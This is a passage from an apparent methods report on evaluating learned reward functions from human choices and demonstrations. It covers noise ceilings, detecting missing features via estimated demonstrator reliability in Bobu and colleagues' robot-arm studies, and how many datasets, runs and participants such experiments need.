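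For people's own preferences, two measures remain. The first is how well each reward class predicts held-out choices, including choices between combinations of features that never appeared in the training questions. The second is how well each learned reward transfers to a changed environment. The experimenter computes a plan from each reward, and the person rates the plans without knowing which reward produced which. The experimenter can also compare each reward's predictions with choices the person makes in the changed environment.

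Accuracy on held-out choices needs to be compared with the highest accuracy possible, which is below 100% when people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone chooses the better option 73% of the time, no reward can predict more than 73% of their answers. Experimenters can estimate this limit by asking some questions twice.

Repeated questions also help detect missing features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) infers the demonstrator's reliability β along with the reward weights, with the length of the weight vector fixed at 1. If β is low for every set of weights, none of the available rewards explains the behaviour well, and a feature may be missing.

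They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right weights. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

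The method sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated how well the robot's features explained people's demonstrations. From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered. When people tried to keep the cup near the table, they lowered it gradually, while the optimal path under the robot's feature lowers it immediately. As a result, a single demonstration looked unreliable even though no feature was missing.

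In the coat and heating example, the best β for a linear reward is zero, as it would be for someone who answers at random. Asking the same question twice can distinguish the two cases. Someone who chooses 10 over 00 in 73% of trials gives the same answer twice about 61% of the time, while someone answering at random does so 50% of the time. A low β with consistent answers suggests that the reward is missing a feature or interaction.

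Bobu and colleagues then ran a small factorial experiment with another 12 people. The factors were whether the robot estimated β or assumed a fixed value, and whether the robot had a feature for what people were correcting. Estimating β reduced regret when the feature was missing and made no detectable difference when it was present. Each person took part in all four conditions, so differences between people could not distort the comparison, and an experiment on reward classes should use the same design.

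*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) lets a person teach a robot a missing feature by moving its arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. A network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it. When experts taught one missing feature, the learned reward was closer to the true one than a network reward trained on demonstrations, for every amount of data tested. The advantage disappeared when novices taught all the features through a simulator, but the network reward in that comparison was still trained on expert demonstrations from the real robot.

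The true reward in these experiments was a weighted sum of the intended features, and the two methods learned from different kinds of data, so the results support teaching features but don't test linearity. Bobu and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison in a footnote, where they also trained a linear reward on features from random, untrained networks. It did consistently worse than the network reward. Random features are a weak choice for a weighted sum, so this result doesn't show that a linear reward would do worse with good features.

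### How many datasets, runs and people

Published experiments use few repeats: three training runs for Tien and colleagues, five for Bıyık and colleagues, nine for the PointMaze returns and ten for the taught features. Whether that is enough depends on how much the results vary. They vary widely in the cell worked by hand, where the linear planner earns either 10 or 0 with equal chance. With three datasets, there is a one in eight chance that it earns 10 on all of them and looks perfect. The standard error of the average return is 5/√n for n datasets, which is 2.9 for three and 1.1 for twenty.

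Twenty datasets per cell seems a reasonable minimum, with the same twenty used for every reward class so that classes can be compared on each dataset. Results can also vary between training runs. A convex fit needs only one run, while the network and the Gaussian process might need five starting points each. Averaging those five before comparing datasets avoids counting them as independent evidence. If the three weighted-sum classes need one run each, the whole design takes 3,120 fits for each amount of data, which is feasible with 44 states. Repeating it with, say, 30, 300 and 3,000 comparisons would show whether a gap between classes shrinks with more data.

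The number of held-out comparisons can be worked out in the same way. In the hand-worked cell, the true reward's log loss is lower than the linear fit's by 0.111 per comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.443. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the experimenter needs about

(2.8 × 0.443/0.111)² ≈ 125

independent comparisons. If the good and bad states differ by half as much, the number rises to about 500. Pairs that share a trajectory are not independent, so the uncertainty should come from resampling whole trajectories.

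In experiments with people, the unit of analysis is the person. In the mini-golf study, each person answered only five test questions, so the Gaussian process's lead over the linear reward comes from just 50 predictions, of which the Gaussian process got 37 right and the linear reward 31. One person's accuracy on five questions has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to show whose preferences are linear. Thirty questions per person would reduce it to about 0.09. For claims about people in general, adding participants matters more than lengthening sessions. The results should include the regret or accuracy for each dataset or person, because an average return of 5 can mean that half the policies were perfect and the other half earned nothing.
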